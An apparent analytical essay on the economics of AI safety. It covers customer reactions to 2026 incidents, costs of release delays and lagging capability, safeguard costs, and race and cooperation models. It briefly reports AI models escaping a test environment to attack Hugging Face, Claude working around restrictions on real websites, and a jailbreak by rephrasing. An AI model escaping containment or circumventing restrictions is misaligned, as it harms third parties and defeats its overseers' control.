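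A company can also use a Chinese model without sending data to its developer, by running it on its own servers or paying an American host. Even Harvey, which serves law firms, uses GLM-5.2. But neither arrangement changes how the model behaves. Taboga reports that Moonshot AI acknowledged Kimi K3 could take unexpected actions when instructions were ambiguous. Demand for K3 still exceeded what Moonshot could serve. Some buyers may not have known about the warning, and others may have used K3 only for tasks where unexpected actions didn't matter.

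Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* suggests that growth in business use of Chinese models "may be overrated" and finds no visible effect on how many businesses pay OpenAI or Anthropic. Distrust may be one reason, but most businesses on Ramp also spend too little on AI to save much by switching.

The best-known removal of an AI tool in 2026 happened because a buyer wanted fewer safeguards. In February, the US Defense Department demanded unrestricted access to Claude and threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026). Anthropic refused because it feared the department would use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. The department ended Anthropic's contract and restricted military contractors from using its technology. That decision threatened Anthropic's partnership with Palantir,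 a large defense contractor, according to Holmes, Muppidi and colleagues in *Anthropic-Palantir Partnership at Risk After Pentagon Decision*. In May, the department signed agreements with seven other AI companies, according to the German broadcaster DW.

The Pentagon found it difficult to give up Claude. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defense leaders' alarm when they realized how much they depended on Anthropic. SiliconANGLE says the Defense Department was reportedly using Claude Mythos Preview despite its own ban. Anthropic had not released that model to the public because it was so good at finding unknown software vulnerabilities. If the report is correct, the department made an exception to a formal ban for an unusually capable model.

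There are no reliable figures for how many other organizations removed AI tools over safety in 2026. Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for three weeks that summer, but on the US government's orders rather than by choice.

### What customers did after the 2026 incidents

In July, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not know about it for several days. If businesses punish unsafe conduct, one might expect OpenAI's customers to have moved to Anthropic in the following weeks.

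Ramp's payment records show no rush among buyers to give up capability for safety. Ramp reports that 43.8% of US businesses paid Anthropic in August, up 0.34 percentage points from July. That share was 34.4% in April and grew by about three points a month before the break-in, then nearly stopped growing. Anthropic did widen its lead over OpenAI in August, so a few customers may have reacted. But business adoption of AI slowed generally that month, and the share of businesses paying for a service doesn't show whether some kept their OpenAI accounts but used them less.

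The best-documented reaction came from the industry. Perrigo reports that Nvidia and dozens of other companies formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defense. Many of them had also signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Safety advocates worried that these models would soon be capable of similar attacks, and that users could remove their safeguards.

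On 9 October, Anthropic also disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. On Databricks' gateway, Claude Opus 5.5 gained far more through early November than Fable 5.1 lost, so customers didn't abandon Claude, although the new model's arrival could have hidden some losses. Total AI spending on Ramp also reached a new peak in October.

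The lawsuits against OpenAI are too recent to have had much measurable effect. Eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October, alleging that the company had misrepresented ChatGPT as safe (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). California sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). No published usage or spending figures link a loss of customers to either suit.

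There is also no public evidence that the incidents changed contract terms. In *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*, Palazzolo reports hearing many stories of large customers renegotiating their annual agreements with model developers, but falling prices would give them a good reason to do that even without safety concerns.

Buyers may have reacted little because they care mostly about harm to themselves. Both developers' incidents happened during testing or internal use, and the immediate victims were other organizations. Customers may also have believed that the products they used had better safeguards, or they may need more time to leave. Replacing a model often takes weeks, and a company with an annual contract may wait until it ends.

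### The move to Claude after the Pentagon dispute

Consumers can change assistants much faster. Anthropic lost its Defense Department contract on Friday 27 February 2026, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department the next day. Claude became the most downloaded app in the US that same day, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day, and US downloads of Claude rose 51%. The movement was smaller than these percentages suggest. ChatGPT's daily US users were down only 2% from the previous week, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

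People also had reasons to switch besides the dispute. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* traces a boycott called QuitGPT to early February, weeks before the contract ended. Its organizers claimed that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel their subscriptions. Even if all of them did, OpenAI would lose only about 1.4% of the 50 million subscribers it reported that month. 9to5Mac notes that Claude had already entered the App Store's top ten on 13 February, after Super Bowl advertisements about OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Anthropic had also made switching easier by letting people import saved memories from other assistants.

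Before these events, ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market had fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while Gemini's had risen from 14.7% to 25.2% (Fortune, 2026).

Claude kept most of its new users for at least a month or two. In surveys by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, 3.0% of US adults had used Claude in the past week in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. Each survey included only about 50 to 90 Claude users, so the rise is uncertain, and none of the surveys predates the dispute. TechRadar cites data from the web analytics company Statcounter on each chatbot's share of referrals from chatbots to other websites. Claude's share more than doubled in March, to 2.91%, and slipped to 2.66% in April, so it kept over four fifths of its gain.

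Claude's paying customers increased by roughly 75% between January and mid-May, according to Indagari, an analytics firm that tracks card payments by about 28 million US consumers. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that the gains continued after a spike in March. But ChatGPT was still far larger and passed a billion monthly users in May.

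YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed 2,439 people who were paying for both assistants in December 2025. By the end of June, about 25% were paying only for Claude and 5% only for ChatGPT. The records don't show why people cancelled, and since they were already paying for Claude before the dispute, they may have preferred its answers.

Probably few of the people who moved gave up much capability, because Claude was at or near the frontier, especially for programming. Some may have lost a feature they liked or met tighter usage limits, but these figures don't record which models they used before and after. The dispute was also about surveillance and weapons rather than whether Claude was safer to use. The switching shows that some consumers will change suppliers over a company's conduct when they have a good alternative, which is a much easier choice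 than accepting a weaker model.

### Did a safety reputation help Anthropic sell to businesses?

*Pathways to AGI* suggests that Claude's popularity after the dispute supports Anthropic's claim that its safety mission and commercial success go together. Consumers may have rewarded Anthropic for its refusal, but most of its growth with businesses could plausibly have come from its models being better at coding.

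The timing of Anthropic's growth suggests that its models' coding ability attracted buyers more than its reputation for safety did. Anthropic has presented itself as safety-focused since its founding, yet fewer than 1% of US businesses in Ramp's data were paying for its products in mid-2023. By April 2026, the share was 34.4%, four times as high as a year earlier and above OpenAI's for the first time, according to VentureBeat. A reputation that Anthropic already had in 2023 can't easily explain this later growth, but the great improvement in its models could.

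Buyers also give capability as their reason for choosing a model. Executives surveyed by Wang and colleagues consistently said that rapid improvements since the second half of 2024 had led them to adopt Anthropic's models for software development and data analysis. Coding accounted for much of Anthropic's growing share of their spending. The researchers' firm is an investor in OpenAI, so it has no obvious interest in praising Anthropic's models. Consumers show a similar pattern. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall but for 33% of coding tasks.

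The dispute came too late to explain the start of this growth. Kharazian reports in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of businesses were paying both OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Much of the later growth came after the dispute, but so did a boom in coding agents, which could also explain it.

A reputation for safety could still have helped Anthropic meet companies' minimum requirements. A bank's security team might reject a supplier it considers careless, and the bank's engineers would then choose the best coding model from the remaining suppliers. But Wang and colleagues found that large companies had come to trust OpenAI too, so this reputation may not have given Anthropic much of an advantage over its main rival.

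Customers may also trust Anthropic because they like its products. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT in Zou's survey, 59% trusted Claude more. But 76% of Claude's users put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with only 41% of people who knew of it but didn't use it. Either using Claude makes people trust it, or people who already trust it are more likely to use it. If a reputation for safety brought in most customers, one would expect that reputation to be stronger among people who hadn't yet tried Claude.

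The coding explanation accounts less well for why Anthropic's share of businesses kept rising until the summer. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Kharazian argues that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, could do the same tasks more cheaply and that switching cost very little. Anthropic's reputation may have helped keep its customers, but so could habit or a belief among engineers that Claude was still better. Anthropic sold frontier models throughout, so its customers never had to decide whether to stay with a model that safety had made clearly weaker than its rivals.

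## Could a developer survive by selling a weaker model for safety's sake?

A leading AI developer could probably survive releasing a model a few months late. One that stayed clearly behind its rivals might survive as a smaller company, but only with income that doesn't depend on capability, and it would struggle to pay for frontier research. No large developer has chosen to stay behind for safety's sake, so the evidence comes from companies that fell behind for other reasons and from models that developers held back for a while or offered to only a few customers.

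### Four ways to hold back

A developer that worries about its strongest model has several options, which cost very different amounts.

| Policy | What customers get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short release delay | The strong model, some months late | OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training it |
| Lasting capability lag | A model that always trails the best one on sale | No large developer has chosen this for safety |
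| Restrictive safeguards | The strong model, with some uses blocked | Claude Fable 5.2 hands many biology and cybersecurity requests to weaker models |
| Internal use only | A weaker model, while the developer's staff use the stronger one | Unreleased research models at Anthropic and OpenAI |

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent the months until March 2023 testing it and making it safer. The delay did OpenAI little visible harm, because GPT-4 was still the most capable model on sale when it came out.

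Anthropic was less fortunate. Time magazine reported in 2024 that the company had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude has never come close to catching up with it among consumers. Claude might have lost anyway, since Anthropic was a small company with no consumer product. But the two cases suggest that how much a delay hurts a developer depends mostly on what rivals release in the meantime.

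A developer can keep its strongest model in-house without selling a weaker one than its rivals do. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had stronger models than they sold, yet Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still led the market. Holding back hurts a developer commercially only when a competitor sells something better.

### What safeguards cost

"Alignment tax" is researchers' term for the capability, speed or money given up to make a model safer. Recent measurements range from almost nothing to half of a model's accuracy, depending on the method.

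Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a safeguard that leaves the main model unchanged. Separate, smaller models screen requests and answers for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. In a test with 10,000 artificial attacks, the screening reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and required 23.7% more computing. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a redesigned version needed only about 1% more computing and refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. For a developer that spends 40% of its revenue on serving customers, that improvement would reduce the cost of screening from about 9.5% of revenue to 0.4%.

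Retraining the model itself can weaken it far more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight reasoning model to give short refusals to harmful requests. Its rate of harmful answers fell from about 60% to under 1%, but its average accuracy on mathematics and science tests fell from about 63% to 32%. Training the model to reason about safety lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers about 31% of the time. These were simple methods applied to a small research model, and the large developers presumably do better.

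Averages also hide how unevenly safety measures affect customers. Most of Fable's customers never ask about viruses or software vulnerabilities, but a cybersecurity company may get a weaker model for much of its work. Safety monitoring can put off customers even when it doesn't affect the answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists Fable's data retention rules among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

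Weak safeguards can also cost a developer sales. According to press reports cited by Fortune (2026), researchers at Amazon got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question. This triggered the government order that took Fable 5 off the market for three weeks in June. A stricter filter would have annoyed some customers, but it might have kept the model on sale.

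### Companies that fell behind

OpenAI's experience shows that a developer can lose its lead and keep growing. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI received half of business spending on model APIs at the end of 2023, 34% in late 2024 and 25% by mid-2025. But total spending grew from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion a year between the last two estimates, so OpenAI's portion rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion. Menlo's later figures imply that OpenAI's share had recovered to about 31% by 2026.

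OpenAI also kept most of its business customers. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) reports that 35.8% of US businesses in its data paid OpenAI in October 2025 and 14.3% paid Anthropic. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Anthropic's share had more than doubled, but OpenAI's had fallen only to 32.3%. Many businesses evidently added Claude without dropping ChatGPT.

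A strong consumer business also helped OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) calls OpenAI "a giant consumer brand" that had expected to earn more than Anthropic that year. A safety-motivated developer could have such a brand, but Anthropic's consumer business is much smaller. OpenAI also never fell far behind, so its survival is weak evidence about how a developer would fare if it lagged by a year or more.

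Meta fell far behind. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in April 2025. Within months, Meta had invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and formed a new research group, which later replaced Llama with the closed Muse models. Meta could afford this because nearly all of its revenue comes from advertising. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026), an analysis for the investment research company PitchBook, estimates that Muse Spark sold for well below what it cost to run. A large company with profits from elsewhere could fund a model that lagged for safety's sake in the same way, but an independent developer could not. Meta spent heavily to catch up, although it could have survived without doing so.

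Mistral, in France, and Cohere, in Canada, have survived by selling customers control, even though their models trail the frontier by a wide margin. Mistral offers European governments and companies an alternative to American suppliers, and Cohere installs models on its customers' own computers. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Cohere's annualized revenue had reached $100 million and that about 85% of its business came from such private installations. In September 2025, Mistral raised €1.7 billion from investors led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

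A safety-motivated developer would find this difficult to copy. The customers are paying to protect their own data and independence, and an American company can't offer a European government independence from America. Private installation also makes it harder for the developer to watch for misuse or withdraw a dangerous model, so a developer that holds back because it fears misuse may not want to sell its models this way. The scale also differs, since Anthropic now earns $100 million in about 13 hours.

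The Chinese developer Zhipu illustrates the risk of falling behind for companies that sell little besides models. Its GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model until Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Taboga reports that Zhipu's shares fell 35.1% between the close of trading on 15 and 17 July, and those of MiniMax, a similar company, fell 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop open-weight models, lost about 1% each, and Xiaomi gained 3.9%. All three have large businesses outside AI.

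Taboga treats these figures as descriptive, because company earnings, a fall in semiconductor stocks and renewed fighting between the US and Iran also moved share prices on those days. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, so customers may have left more slowly or not at all. A week after Kimi K3's release, the legal software company Harvey was still using GLM-5.2 for everyday tasks. But Zhipu needs investors to fund its next model, and an independent developer that lagged for safety's sake would need them too.

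### What a delay or a lag costs

How much revenue a developer loses depends on how long its model stays behind. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, with 70 from customers who want the most capable model and 30 from customers who care more about price, habit or existing contracts. A rival then releases a better model, and the developer loses 40% of the capability-driven spending. That loss comes to 28 if the gap lasts a year, or 7 if it lasts a quarter.

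| What happens | Revenue lost in the first year |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay, and everyone comes back | 7 |
| Three-month delay, and half of the lost spending stays away for the rest of the year | 17.5 |
| Lasting lag | 28 |

In the middle case, the developer loses 7 during the delay and another 10.5 over the following nine months. These percentages are assumptions, and nobody has measured how much spending the developer would lose.

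Switching costs help the developer at first, because a company that needs weeks to replace a model has little reason to do so for a three-month gap. If these costs stop half of the customers who would otherwise leave, they halve all three losses. But customers who do leave face the same costs if they want to return. If none came back that year, the loss from the three-month delay would be 28, the same as from the lasting lag.

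A safety premium would have to be large to make up for a lasting lag. If the developer keeps 72 of every 100 in revenue, a 10% premium would bring in only 7.2 more. Recovering the lost 28 would take a premium of 39%. If only the customers who don't choose models by capability would pay extra, they would have to pay almost twice as much. Buyers have shown little willingness to pay for other people's safety, so a premium this large seems unlikely.

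Lower development costs could matter more. A developer that stays behind the leading models can learn from published research and wait for computing to get cheaper. Taboga reports that DeepSeek put the computing cost of training the base model for R1 at about $5.6 million, while outside estimates for three leading models of 2023 and 2024 ran from $79 million to $192 million. The gap is large, though DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier experiments and some analysts doubt it.

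Suppose the developer in the example originally spent 40 a year serving customers and 40 developing models, leaving a profit of 20. The next table shows how a lasting lag would change that.

| Costs after falling behind | Revenue | Serving | Development | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving costs fall with sales, and development becomes cheaper | 72 | 28.8 | 25 | 18.2 |
| Serving costs fall with sales, and development costs the same | 72 | 28.8 | 40 | 3.2 |
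| Long contracts keep all computing costs fixed | 72 | 40 | 40 | −8 |

The developer is almost as profitable as before if it can cut its research budget, and loses money if it can't cut anything. A company that trains a frontier model and keeps it in-house saves nothing on development, so the middle row is its best case unless the stronger model makes its staff more productive.

Rapid growth can offset a large loss of sales. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026. If it had then lost 28% of its third-quarter sales, its revenue would still have been about 6% higher than in the second quarter. In a slower market, the same loss would reduce a developer's revenue.

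In the example, all revenue is also equally profitable. Rolfes estimates that a million tokens of text cost $6 to $8 to produce. At $7, the developer keeps 72% of the price of Claude Opus 4.8 and 86% of the price of Claude Mythos 5, which costs twice as much. If these estimates are right, a developer that gives up its strongest model loses a larger share of its profit than of its sales. However, this calculation uses the same running cost for every model, which probably understates the profit on small models.

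### Could Anthropic afford to wait?

Anthropic is the obvious test case because it presents itself as safety-focused and has published its accounts. If the example's assumptions held for its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, a three-month delay would cost it about $4.8 billion, and a lasting lag would cost about $19 billion a year.

Anthropic could pay for the delay out of savings. Mowshowitz calculates from the October filing that the company had $131 billion on hand. That could even cover the cost of the lasting lag for several years, if Anthropic had no other large expenses.

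But Anthropic has other bills. Fortune reported in November that the company had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Paid evenly over ten years, that would be $89.5 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annual revenue of about $68 billion at the third-quarter rate. Its plans therefore depend on much higher sales, which a lasting lag in capability would put at risk. Some of the contracts may be flexible, and Anthropic might resell computing capacity it didn't need. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes The Register's observation that much of this capacity comes from customers who are also competitors.

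The loss would also be uneven, because a few customers provide most of the money. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* reports Ramp's finding that this concentration has held steady as more businesses have started paying for AI. Among 1,000 business customers, ten would provide 80% of the revenue, or 8% each on average. Losing three or four of them could cause the loss of 28 in the example.

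PYMNTS adds that two customers, the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Estimates from mid-2025 were similar, but the company has grown so much since that the share is probably lower now. Both tools let users choose among several developers' models, so their traffic can quickly move to another developer. Concentration may also differ among customers outside Ramp's data.

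Large customers don't all want the strongest model. PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) describes a limit on what even the biggest spenders will pay for it. Large customers may also have annual contracts, so Anthropic might lose few of them if its models caught up before the contracts came up for renewal, but it could lose many if its models were still behind after those negotiations.

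Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic is reportedly targeting a $2 trillion valuation for its stock market listing, which is about 31 times its annualized revenue in July, Rolfes told Morningstar in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. At that multiple, losing $1 billion of annual revenue would reduce the company's value by about $31 billion, before investors lower their expectations of growth. Morningstar advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models.

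### What Anthropic promises about delays

Anthropic tells investors that it may delay releases, restrict access or withhold a model from general use. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that a team at the company first tests whether each new model could help cyberattackers, and that Anthropic then decides case by case. This process lets Anthropic delay a release but doesn't require it to. According to *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026), Anthropic also admits in the filing that commercial goals and competitive pressure affect its safety decisions.

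Ordinary shareholders would find it hard to force Anthropic to release a model. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the directors, and the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. So Anthropic's leaders could legally accept a loss for safety's sake, but shareholders would also find it hard to stop them from releasing a model too early.

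Sharma reports that the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the decision. If they want to proceed mainly because other companies' models already create similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve. Sharma recommends that a board ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving any launch, so that it knows whether the company could afford to refuse.

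The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

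The person who led the change defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that the company replaced its one binding commitment with goals it grades itself, and notes that it was worth only about $4 billion when it made that commitment. Either way, a developer with an unusually strong interest in safety decided it could not promise to stop alone.

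The October filing takes a similar position. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A company that believes this will be much more willing to delay selling a model than to stop its own researchers from using it.

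Anthropic has nevertheless accepted some losses. It gave up its Defense Department contract, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or look elsewhere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says the company has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to follow its mission. He has an interest in saying so, but the lost contract at least is a matter of record.

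### Models that developers held back

Anthropic has found a way to earn money from a model without selling it to everyone. In spring 2026, it gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers could use a similar model. In July, Rolfes described the preview's successor, Mythos 5, as Anthropic's limited-availability flagship. Mythos 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8.

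A restricted release can bring in part of the revenue that a full release would. If a few large customers provide most of a developer's income, releasing the model only to them could preserve most of that income. But the developer would have to trust them, and the biggest buyers aren't always the safest. A restricted release also requires the government's cooperation. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reports that after the June export restriction, Anthropic at first received only limited permission to release Mythos 5.

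The suspension of Fable 5 that month is a rough test of what happens when a developer's strongest general model becomes unavailable. In Ramp's data, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose from about 42.4% in June to 43.5% in July, so customers did not leave in large numbers. But three weeks is less time than many companies need to change models, and customers could still use Opus 4.8, which was near the frontier. They also knew that a government order, rather than Anthropic's caution, had removed Fable. Fortune reported concern that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries.

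By November, developers were considering restrictions that could last much longer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates. They told Axios that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some employees wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Some feared that executives would put profits first.

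A developer can benefit commercially from its strongest model without selling it, by using it internally to write code, run experiments and improve the weaker models it does sell. Mills reports that some people in the industry would give outsiders access to the strongest model only through finished products for business, science or mathematics. Customers would benefit from the model without being able to give it any instruction they liked.

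Selling a weaker model would reduce the danger that a customer misuses it, but not the danger that the developer loses control of a stronger model kept internal. Unreleased OpenAI models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic warns in its filing that misaligned models could undermine its research or add vulnerabilities to its systems, according to Nolan. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson also said the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, and might hold back again even at a cost. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

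### Why a lag might be affordable

Many buyers already choose weaker models for much of their work. A careful developer that stayed a fixed distance behind the frontier would still give those customers a better model every year.

A developer that sold a weaker model for safety's sake wouldn't need to win the whole market. If business spending on AI doubled in a year, a company whose share fell by 40% would still earn 20% more than before. The developer could also avoid some of the expense of being first, and a reputation for caution might keep it on banks' and hospitals' lists of approved suppliers. If a reckless rival then caused a serious accident, customers and governments might turn to the developer with the better record, but governments might also restrict the whole industry.

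Anthropic's third quarter somewhat supports this view. Mowshowitz attributes its slower growth partly to "a rough patch in terms of relative practical model quality", when customers disliked several Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Revenue still grew by nearly half in three months, though Anthropic remained close to the frontier throughout.

### Why a lag would probably shrink the company

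The customers who spend the most are often the ones for whom small differences in capability matter. For a customer who retries until the model succeeds, Rolfes calculates the cost of a completed task like this:

cost per completed task = (price per attempt + failure rate × cost of a failure) / success rate

Suppose a frontier model costs $0.60 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. The formula gives the discount at which a less reliable model would cost the customer the same overall.

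| Weaker model's success rate | A failure costs $1 | A failure costs $17 |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 6% | 65% |
| 85% | 15% | No discount is large enough |

When a failure costs $17, about ten minutes of an employee's time in Rolfes's estimate, even a free 85% model would cost a customer more per completed task than the frontier model ($3.00 compared with $2.56). The success rates are assumptions, and real gaps between models vary by task. But the arithmetic shows why a developer can't always keep its customers by charging less.

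On easier work, where the lag matters little, the developer would compete with much cheaper open-weight models. Rolfes expects price competition to hurt suppliers that are neither the cheapest nor the most reliable. A developer that lagged for safety's sake would risk becoming one of them, with the expenses of a large research company and a product that cheap rivals could match a few months later.

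Losing customers could also undo much of the safety benefit. If they move to a less careful developer's stronger model, just as many dangerous models will be in use, with weaker safeguards. If the more careful developer then left the market, that would still help if having one fewer competitor slowed the race, but the remaining companies would also have more money for research.

Amodei argues for staying near the front because a leading company can induce others to adopt its practices, by attracting talented staff and setting an example. He concedes that a company that is behind can still do this to some extent, and that a leader speeds up the whole field, which is a drawback of the strategy.

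A developer could therefore survive a lasting lag in capability if it had cheap operations, loyal customers or a rich owner, but probably not as one of the leading companies. Anthropic has the financial commitments of a frontier developer and depends on a small number of heavy users, so it would find a lasting lag much harder to survive than Cohere or Meta has. However, it should have enough money on hand to survive several delays of a few months each.

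### If every developer slows down

Most of these losses occur because customers can go to a rival. Suppose two developers each earn 100 and both have a dangerous new model ready. If only one releases its model, it takes 28 in revenue from the other. If both hold back, each loses 5 because some customers postpone new projects. The table shows what one developer earns.

| | Rival releases | Rival holds back |
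|---|---|---|
| Developer releases | 100 | 128 |
| Developer holds back | 72 | 95 |

Each company earns more by releasing, whatever its rival does. Yet if both held back, each would lose only 5, a small loss if it avoids a serious accident. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma if both companies would prefer joint restraint to joint release.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a more extreme version, in which each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race, and its AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

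If the teams know each other's capabilities, the model gives a simple limit on how careful the leader can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The runner-up could win by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore accepts defeat only if:

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ / e

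With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can choose up to 0.6. A larger lead or a less hostile rival lets the leader be more cautious. Armstrong and colleagues also found that additional teams can increase the danger. More information about capabilities can too, because a team that knows it is narrowly behind has a reason to take risks.

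The real market is less harsh, because several companies can sell models at once and a company that releases late loses only part of its revenue. But the limit helps explain why OpenAI could easily delay GPT-4. OpenAI had a long lead in 2022, and no company has had a similar lead since.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats safety as a collective action problem and names five conditions that would make cooperation easier: trust that others will cooperate, a shared benefit if everyone does, little harm to a company whose partners break the agreement, little gain from breaking it, and a shared loss if cooperation fails. In the two-developer example, a company that keeps its word while its rival cheats earns 72 instead of 95, a loss of 23. The rival earns 128 instead of 95, a gain of 33. A penalty above 33 would remove the reason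 to cheat, if someone could detect the cheating.

Several recent proposals try to create these conditions. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for independent evaluators with employee-like access, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and international coordination. The evaluators would build trust by checking whether each company kept its commitments. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. He noted that some agreements between competitors would be legally difficult without government support.

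In November, Amodei proposed making parts of this compulsory. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The wait would apply to internal research rather than sales, so a developer might still be able to sell the model in the meantime. It would slow the work Anthropic considers most important to winning, but it would slow American rivals equally.

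In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only once they have shown that their safeguards are adequate. A cautious developer that stopped at the agreed limit would then sell a model as capable as that of any competitor that complied, and the companies would compete on price, speed and reliability.

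A joint slowdown might also fit huge computing contracts better than a lag by one company. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers shift computers away from capabilities research and publish audited figures to prove it. In their example, this research takes 66% of a developer's computing without pacing. With pacing, it takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%, so the developer could keep using the computers it had promised to pay for. They think simple reporting would be too easy to cheat, but stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

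In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin warns that competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. Companies outside an agreement to slow down would gain from it. Mozilla estimates that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are about four months behind. If American developers paused for three months and Chinese ones didn't, the gap could shrink to one month, and after a six-month pause the Chinese models could be ahead. The gap might close more slowly if Chinese developers rely on learning from American models, but nobody knows how much they do. Amodei proposes seeking an understanding with China while keeping the export controls on advanced chips, which would limit how quickly Chinese developers could catch up.
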